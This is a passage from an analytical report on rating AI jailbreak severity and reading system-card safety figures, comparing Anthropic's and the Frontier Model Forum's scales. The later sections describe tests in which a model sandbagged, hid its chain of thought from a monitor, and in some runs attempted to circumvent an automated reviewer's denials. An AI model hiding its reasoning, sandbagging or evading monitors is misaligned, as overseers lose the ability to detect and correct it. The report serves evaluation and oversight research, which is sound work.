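- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores 0.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, raters add the four scores and convert the total into a level. Adding suits an exponential scale, because if each point on any axis doubled the risk, two extra points would quadruple it. But it also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. For example, a jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 for discoverability gets the same total as one that scores 2 for capability gain and 1 for discoverability, if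 their other scores match, even though the second gives an attacker more capability.

To correct for this, raters may raise the computed level but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include output that is dangerous by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another unfixed one.

The rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing severity level and then arguing for a lower one, but the developer can still choose low scores. A zero for capability gain matters most because it ends the calculation. Anthropic's argument about the Amazon report, that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, amounts to a zero on this score, so the jailbreak behind an 18-day suspension would be rated informational.

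### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, which many other programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a model that finds the flaw only after someone jailbreaks the model, and asks how serious that jailbreak would be at different times.

Two of the severity scale's examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the Log4Shell flaw, so the capability gain is well above zero. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, which would lower the total. But raters could still raise the severity level, because Anthropic's reasons for doing so include the discovery of a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even by a narrow or unreliable technique.

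In the third example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, Log4Shell. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in all three examples, and only the available tools have changed.

A change in severity is therefore weak evidence of a change in the safeguards. If a developer reports ten jailbreaks rated high or critical this year and two next year, its classifiers may have improved. Or jailbreaks may be just as frequent, but more of them score zero because competitors have released stronger models. The developer could distinguish these explanations by also reporting how often its classifiers missed requests they should have blocked.

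The level also doesn't show which layer failed. A classifier miss and a routing fault could both lead to a CJS-3 jailbreak, and the developer would need the diagnostic steps to tell them apart. The same fault could also produce jailbreaks at several levels, depending on what attackers used it for.

Rating consequences still makes sense when a company has to decide what to fix first. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft similarly says that people should judge a real incident's severity by results such as unauthorised access to data, not by the jailbreak technique alone.

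Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools creates a harder problem when several companies' models have the same weakness. If three jailbroken models can all help with the same new kind of attack, each developer can point to the other two and rate the severity of its own jailbreak at zero. This is reasonable for a single developer, because fixing one model wouldn't stop an attacker who can use another. But if all three reason this way, none has an urgent reason to act, even though attackers can now do something they couldn't do before.

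### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum published the first version of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026, with four axes that closely match those in Anthropic's framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents strikingly similar but reports no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. Anthropic probably had a part in it, because it is a founding member of the Forum and said in June that it was drafting a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also Forum members.

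| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large gain in speed for experts | 3: about as capable as a model with no safeguards |
| Zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | No better than existing tools; left to platform policies and ordinary security ratings |
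| Zero for breadth or scope | Works on only one vulnerability | Works for only one action or target |
| Role of capability gain | One of four scores in a sum, unless it is zero | Both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |

The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. It also uses a baseline that moves as tools improve. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic gives an attacker little, because criminals already sell this service. The jailbreak would score higher if the model could outperform those services.

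The most useful difference is that the top score for capability gain requires a comparison with the same model running without safeguards. Suppose existing tools complete 20% of a set of attack tasks and the unprotected model completes 80%. A jailbreak that lets the protected model complete 50% closes half the gap. The Forum may not intend its scores to be proportional in this way, but the two end points make it much clearer what a rater has to measure. The rater also needs results from the unprotected model, which the developer would have to produce or let someone else produce.

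Making capability gain a ceiling also helps with the problem of addition, since a jailbreak that gives attackers very little shouldn't get a high rating just because it is easy to find. The Forum says that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers should ignore it. This partly answers the case of the three developers, who would still have to deal with the weakness under their ordinary policies.

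The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari reports that the Forum also plans to test it on a range of jailbreaks.

### Developers rating their own failures

An obvious objection to both scales is that AI developers wrote them. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional hearing in June that the Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose six member companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accuses Anthropic of trying to write rules that the entire industry may have to follow. Techzine still agrees that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most, though it admits knowing very little about the details.

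Developers have information that a good scale needs, such as what their models can do without safeguards. They also compete with one another, and Amazon's researchers had just exposed a weakness in an Anthropic model, so the companies have some reason to want a scale that doesn't favour whoever made the model. But all six would benefit from a scale that seldom produces a critical rating. Anthropic has asked universities, civil society and governments for criticism, and says governments should eventually write rules of this kind into regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

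Who assigns the scores may matter more than who wrote the axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that even established testing organisations get uneven responses when they report jailbreaks. They say developers listen but dispute the severity, decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale could at least make these disputes more specific, because a researcher who thinks a rating is too low could say which of the four scores is wrong and why. This would work better if the developer and the person who found the jailbreak each published their scores, and a body such as CAISI or AISI decided between them.

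Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three established systems for ordinary software flaws. CVSS scores a flaw's severity, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how to respond. Anthropic's draft combines severity and likelihood in a single number, which can hide whether a jailbreak is severe or likely to be used. A powerful jailbreak that only one trusted researcher knows about leaves time for a careful fix, while a weaker one that is already circulating may need fixing quickly. The Forum's separate scores for severity and likelihood would preserve this distinction if developers published both.

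Neither scale sets a level at which a government should suspend a model. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, but this promise binds only Anthropic. If the CJS scale had existed on 12 June, Anthropic would presumably have given the Amazon jailbreak a zero for capability gain. Officials who feared that the method could reach Mythos 5's abilities would have scored it higher, and the two sides would still have needed to test the jailbreak on harder targets to find out who was right.

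## Reporting each layer and reading the reports

Outsiders usually can't switch off a product's classifiers or read its logs, so they depend on what the developer publishes, mainly in system cards. One card can contain figures for the model alone, a classifier and the whole product, and a reader who confuses them can draw a false conclusion even when the figures are accurate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

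OpenAI's card for Astra covers the model, the monitors and the full system in one document. Anthropic's papers on Constitutional Classifiers go into more detail about one kind of layer, but they compare designs that guarded different models.

| | OpenAI's Astra card | Anthropic's classifier research |
|---|---|---|
| Model with filters off | Yes, for refusals, jailbreaks and alignment | Yes, for synthetic jailbreaks in 2025 |
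| Classifier alone | Yes, for the misuse monitor and several misalignment monitors | Yes, on stored attacks and real traffic |
| Full system | Yes, for biology and cybersecurity | Yes, in bounties and a public demo |
| Outside testers | AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed firms | Bounty hunters, demo participants and FAR.AI |
| Correlation between model and classifier failures | No figure | No figure |

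The table omits Google, Meta and xAI, but their absence is not evidence of how much they disclose. FAR.AI's leaderboard includes a Google model and an xAI model, though FAR.AI tested them only as complete products.

A report can list many outside testers without each having tested thoroughly. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment, because the time was short and Astra often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

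Finding the right document can also take some work. The Astra card is no longer OpenAI's newest. By late November, OpenAI listed a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber and a GPT-6.1 Terra addendum to the Astra card. Someone who wants to assess GPT-6 Sol needs two documents, because its test scores are in an appendix to the Astra card and its safeguards are described in the GPT-5.6 card.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that are the same model with different levels of safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hacking score for Mythos 5.1 therefore doesn't show what a member of the public can get from Fable 5.1.

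Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 can also distort test scores. The fallback covers biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers) as well as cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A biology test run on Fable 5 could therefore partly measure Opus 4.8, unless the tester uses Anthropic's notices to count Opus 4.8's answers separately.

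### Working out which layers were running

OpenAI often explains in the introduction to a group of tests which safeguards were on. These are some of the phrases it uses in the Astra card:

| Wording | Test | What was running |
|---|---|---|
| "without system-level safeguards" | Main safety benchmarks | The model alone |
| "with U18 protections in place" | Tests for users under 18 | The model with protections for teenagers |
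| "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | Gray Swan's prompt injection test | The model with unspecified safeguards |
| "Base Model (without confirmation policy)" | Workplace tests | The trained model without one part of its usual prompt |
| "end-to-end performance" | Misuse monitor test | Both tiers of the monitor |

The first two rows come from neighbouring parts of the card. For the main safety benchmarks, OpenAI tested the model by itself on difficult conversations drawn from real use. For the under-18 tests, it left the outside protections on. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, but it's hard to tell which layer caused the improvement. OpenAI's protections for teenagers include both trained behaviour and outside measures, such as limits on what sensitive content they can see. OpenAI also added new under-18 training to Astra. That training may explain the whole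 improvement, but only a run with the outside protections off could confirm it.

OpenAI comes closer to this in its tests on self-harm and violence, where a user's intent becomes clear only over a whole conversation. It ran the prompts on the model alone and again with its safety context safeguard. The difference between the two results is a direct estimate of what the safeguard contributes.

Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection is less clear. Given 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against Sol. The term "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" is ambiguous because most safeguards are outside the weights. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether Sol had equivalent safeguards. If Sol didn't, some of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

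Familiar terms can also mislead readers. In the workplace tests, for example, "base model" means the fully trained Astra without the confirmation policy. The term usually means a model that has finished its initial training on text but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or refuse.

"Refusal" is even more ambiguous. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, it means that the model itself refuses. In the card for an image product, OpenAI uses "upstream refusals" for requests that a classifier stops before they reach the image generator. SecureBio's refusal rate for Astra includes both blocks by the safeguards and answers that give no real help. The three rates aren't directly comparable because the first describes a model, the second a classifier and the third a whole system.

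### Figures that depend on two layers

Some figures appear to describe the model but also depend on a monitor. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, had Astra and Sol each redo the last step, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 it raised for Sol.

The monitor judges the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's tends to reveal less about misbehaviour than Sol's. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious violations but only 60% of Astra's, with no false alarms. The true counts would be about 81 and 57, so Astra would have misbehaved 30% less often, not 53%. These recall figures are invented, and the real distortion could be much smaller, because OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without any chain of thought. But a count of flags can fall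 because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more, so a card should give the monitor's recall for each model alongside the count.

The same name can also refer to tests of different layers. Auto-review is a second model that checks some of the commands an agent wants to run and can deny them. One OpenAI test starts just after a denial and measures whether the agent tries to get around it. Astra never did, which is evidence for a claim about the model. The test doesn't measure whether Auto-review denies the right commands.

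OpenAI tested that separately for dots, its always-on agents. It had Astra edit records of real agent work to create 30 disallowed actions in each of six categories, and measured how many Auto-review rejected. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review denied ordinary work. This is a good design because it measures both kinds of error, although some of those denials could be correct. But with only 30 actions per category, even if Auto-review had caught all of them in one category, its true miss rate there could still be almost 10%.

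A single table can mix two versions of a model. In the appendix for the smaller GPT-6 models, OpenAI gives Astra's results on four tests of advanced biological ability. Two figures in the Astra column come from the helpful-only version, because OpenAI reports whichever result is closest to its danger threshold. This is a cautious way to judge capability, and OpenAI marks it with an asterisk. But a reader who missed the asterisk would think the whole column described the model that people can use.

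The amount of reasoning the tester allows also matters. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the model that way, and its capability tests at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the two sets of results don't describe the same configuration. An attacker would probably choose the most capable setting, where the safety scores might be different.

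Sometimes a card has no separate result for a particular product. OpenAI treated most of its GPT-5.5 safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model with more parallel computation. It tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could change the risk. Using proxy results is reasonable for ordinary refusals because the two products share weights, but the argument is weaker for anything that depends on how long or how widely the model searches for an answer.

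### The closest OpenAI comes to measuring joint failure

Joint failure depends on the miss rate on the model's own outputs. OpenAI measured something close to this for misalignment monitors by instructing Astra to attack a honeypot and counting how many of the successful attacks a monitor detected.

A monitor that could read only the chain of thought caught every attack. After OpenAI added a message telling Astra that such a monitor was watching, the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also read Astra's actions still caught every attack.

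The first monitor's miss rate therefore depended on what the model knew about the monitor. A developer that tested the monitor only on stored examples would not have discovered this. The second monitor's encouraging result applies to fewer cases than it appears to, because an attack on a honeypot is easy to recognise from the actions alone.

Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, is much harder to spot. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on software tasks and ran the first layer of its production monitoring over the results. The monitor caught fewer than half of the cases, and only 2.1% when OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI designed this layer to catch more than the second layer does, so the second is unlikely to catch the rest. Because OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, these results don't show how often it would do so unprompted. But they show that a company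 can truthfully say "we monitor all agents" even if its monitor misses almost all of one kind of misbehaviour.

### Classifiers with their own documents

Some classifiers need their own documentation because other companies can use them without the model they were built to protect. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that screens text and images. The model returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. Developers who set their own thresholds on the scores will get different error rates from those who rely on the flags, so any published error rate for this model has to come with the threshold used.

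Reporting is most needed where outsiders can do the least testing. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers that look for new child sexual abuse images rather than copies of known ones. Possessing such images is illegal, so independent researchers can't simply build a test set. The article argues that companies in this small market have little incentive to publish a rigorous analysis, since their few customers would find it costly to switch. The article calls for model cards that compare performance on photographs and AI-generated images. A classifier trained mainly on photographs could have a low average miss rate and still miss many generated images, which this comparison would show.

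### The report behind the card

OpenAI publishes only a summary of Astra's safeguards against severe harm. The full version is an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the recommendation of the company's Safety Advisory Group and the decision by OpenAI's leaders that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI says it keeps the rest private because it includes information that could help attackers.

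OpenAI's own red-teamers found jailbreaks more easily because they had inside information, which supports this reason. An attacker who knew exactly which topics trigger the first tier, or where the threshold is, could spend less time guessing. The details of OpenAI's biological threat scenarios could help someone cause harm even if they never used Astra.

But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient. The company had a reason to reach that conclusion because it wanted to release the product. Outsiders also can't tell whether the summary leaves out a bad result along with the dangerous details.

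The security reason for withholding information is much stronger for some details than for others. A list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. A false-positive rate, a test's size, or the hours a red-teaming firm spent would help them very little. A miss rate is in between, because attackers might choose the subject where a monitor is weakest. Yet OpenAI published its monitor's recall for GPT-5.6 by subject, so it evidently accepted that risk.

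OpenAI already uses a partial solution for the most sensitive material. It shared its biological threat scenarios with selected outside experts for feedback and validation. It could do the same with the full Safeguards Report and let the reviewers publish their conclusions, including whether the public summary is fair. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, so this would work best if OpenAI couldn't choose them alone or veto what they wrote.

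### What outside standards ask for

In 2025, AISI published voluntary principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. A developer following them states what its safeguards have to achieve, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why all this is enough. The developer doesn't have to report separate results for every layer, because the final judgement is about the whole set of safeguards. It could support that judgement with tests of single layers or with attacks on the finished product.

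The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, although companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company that signs up gives the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. The report has to describe the safety measures, how they meet the code's requirements, and what their limitations are. This comes closer to a layer-by-layer account, but a report can describe a classifier's limitations without giving a measured miss rate. The public may see only a summary.

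California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require error rates for each safeguard, so a developer could comply without publishing any figures about its classifiers.

SB 53 lets a developer remove information to protect things like trade secrets or public safety, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version for five years. If developers followed the same rule for every figure they leave out of a system card, readers could tell whether a company withheld a result or never ran the test.

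Another way to organise the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Companies have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and OpenAI made a proposal about safety cases in September 2026.

Suppose a developer wants to show that harmful content H gets through in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. It could divide this into three claims:

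- The model produces H in at most 2% of attempts.
- The classifier misses at most 5% of the H that this model produces.
- Both layers are running in every version of the product.

The phrase "that this model produces" is essential, because a claim about H in general would also need the independence assumption. In a well-made safety case, the developer has to write down such assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

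A safety case can also treat the layers as a single system. The developer could attack the finished product 3,000 times and, if it found no failures, claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 for attacks of that kind. This argument is simpler and doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. But the developer can't tell which layer stopped the attacks, so it would have to repeat the whole test whenever it changed either one.

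So neither the three standards nor the general idea of a safety case requires a measured result for each layer. A modest addition would require any developer that credits a safeguard with reducing a risk to publish results with and without it. If the results are too sensitive to publish, the developer could give them to an outside reviewer.

### A checklist for readers

Readers can ask seven questions about any safety figure. The last column applies them to SecureBio's finding that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests.

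| Check | What to ask | SecureBio's 82.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Is this the released model, an early checkpoint, a helpful-only version or a classifier? How much reasoning could it use? | Astra in a configuration that OpenAI supplied for safeguard testing |
| Layers active | Which filters, prompts and account controls were on? | Refusal training and safeguards together, with no separate result for each |
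| Scope | Which content, users and product does the figure cover? | Biology requests that SecureBio thought a system should refuse |
| Attacker effort | How skilled were the attackers, and how many attempts did they get? | A set of test requests, not a long search for a jailbreak |
| Both error rates | How much harmful content got through, and how much harmless content did the system block? | 17.1% of harmful requests got through, and the system turned away 4.7% of benign ones |
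| Correlated failure | Did anyone test the classifier on this model's own failures? | Their combined effect is in the total, but nobody can separate it out |
| Changes since the test | Has the developer changed the model, a layer or the test itself? | The result is from Astra's launch, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Two figures that seem to measure the same thing can reflect different amounts of attacker effort. OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection gives Astra a failure rate of 0.21% per query, while Gray Swan's gives 8.5% over 15 attempts. The extra attempts explain much of the gap. If they were independent and equally likely to succeed, the failure rate would be about 0.6% per attempt. Total effort can also be hard to compare. OpenAI reported over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated jailbreak searches for GPT-5.6, compared with 200,000 for Astra, but the Astra figure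 covers only one part of the work.

The last check includes changes to the test because a score can change while the model stays the same. In the original Astra card, Sol tried to get around Auto-review's denials in 5% of runs. Nineteen days later, OpenAI published results from a slightly updated version of the test, in which Sol's rate was 7.3%. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released. Readers should compare two models within one edition of a card where they can, and check the change log before quoting a number from an old copy.
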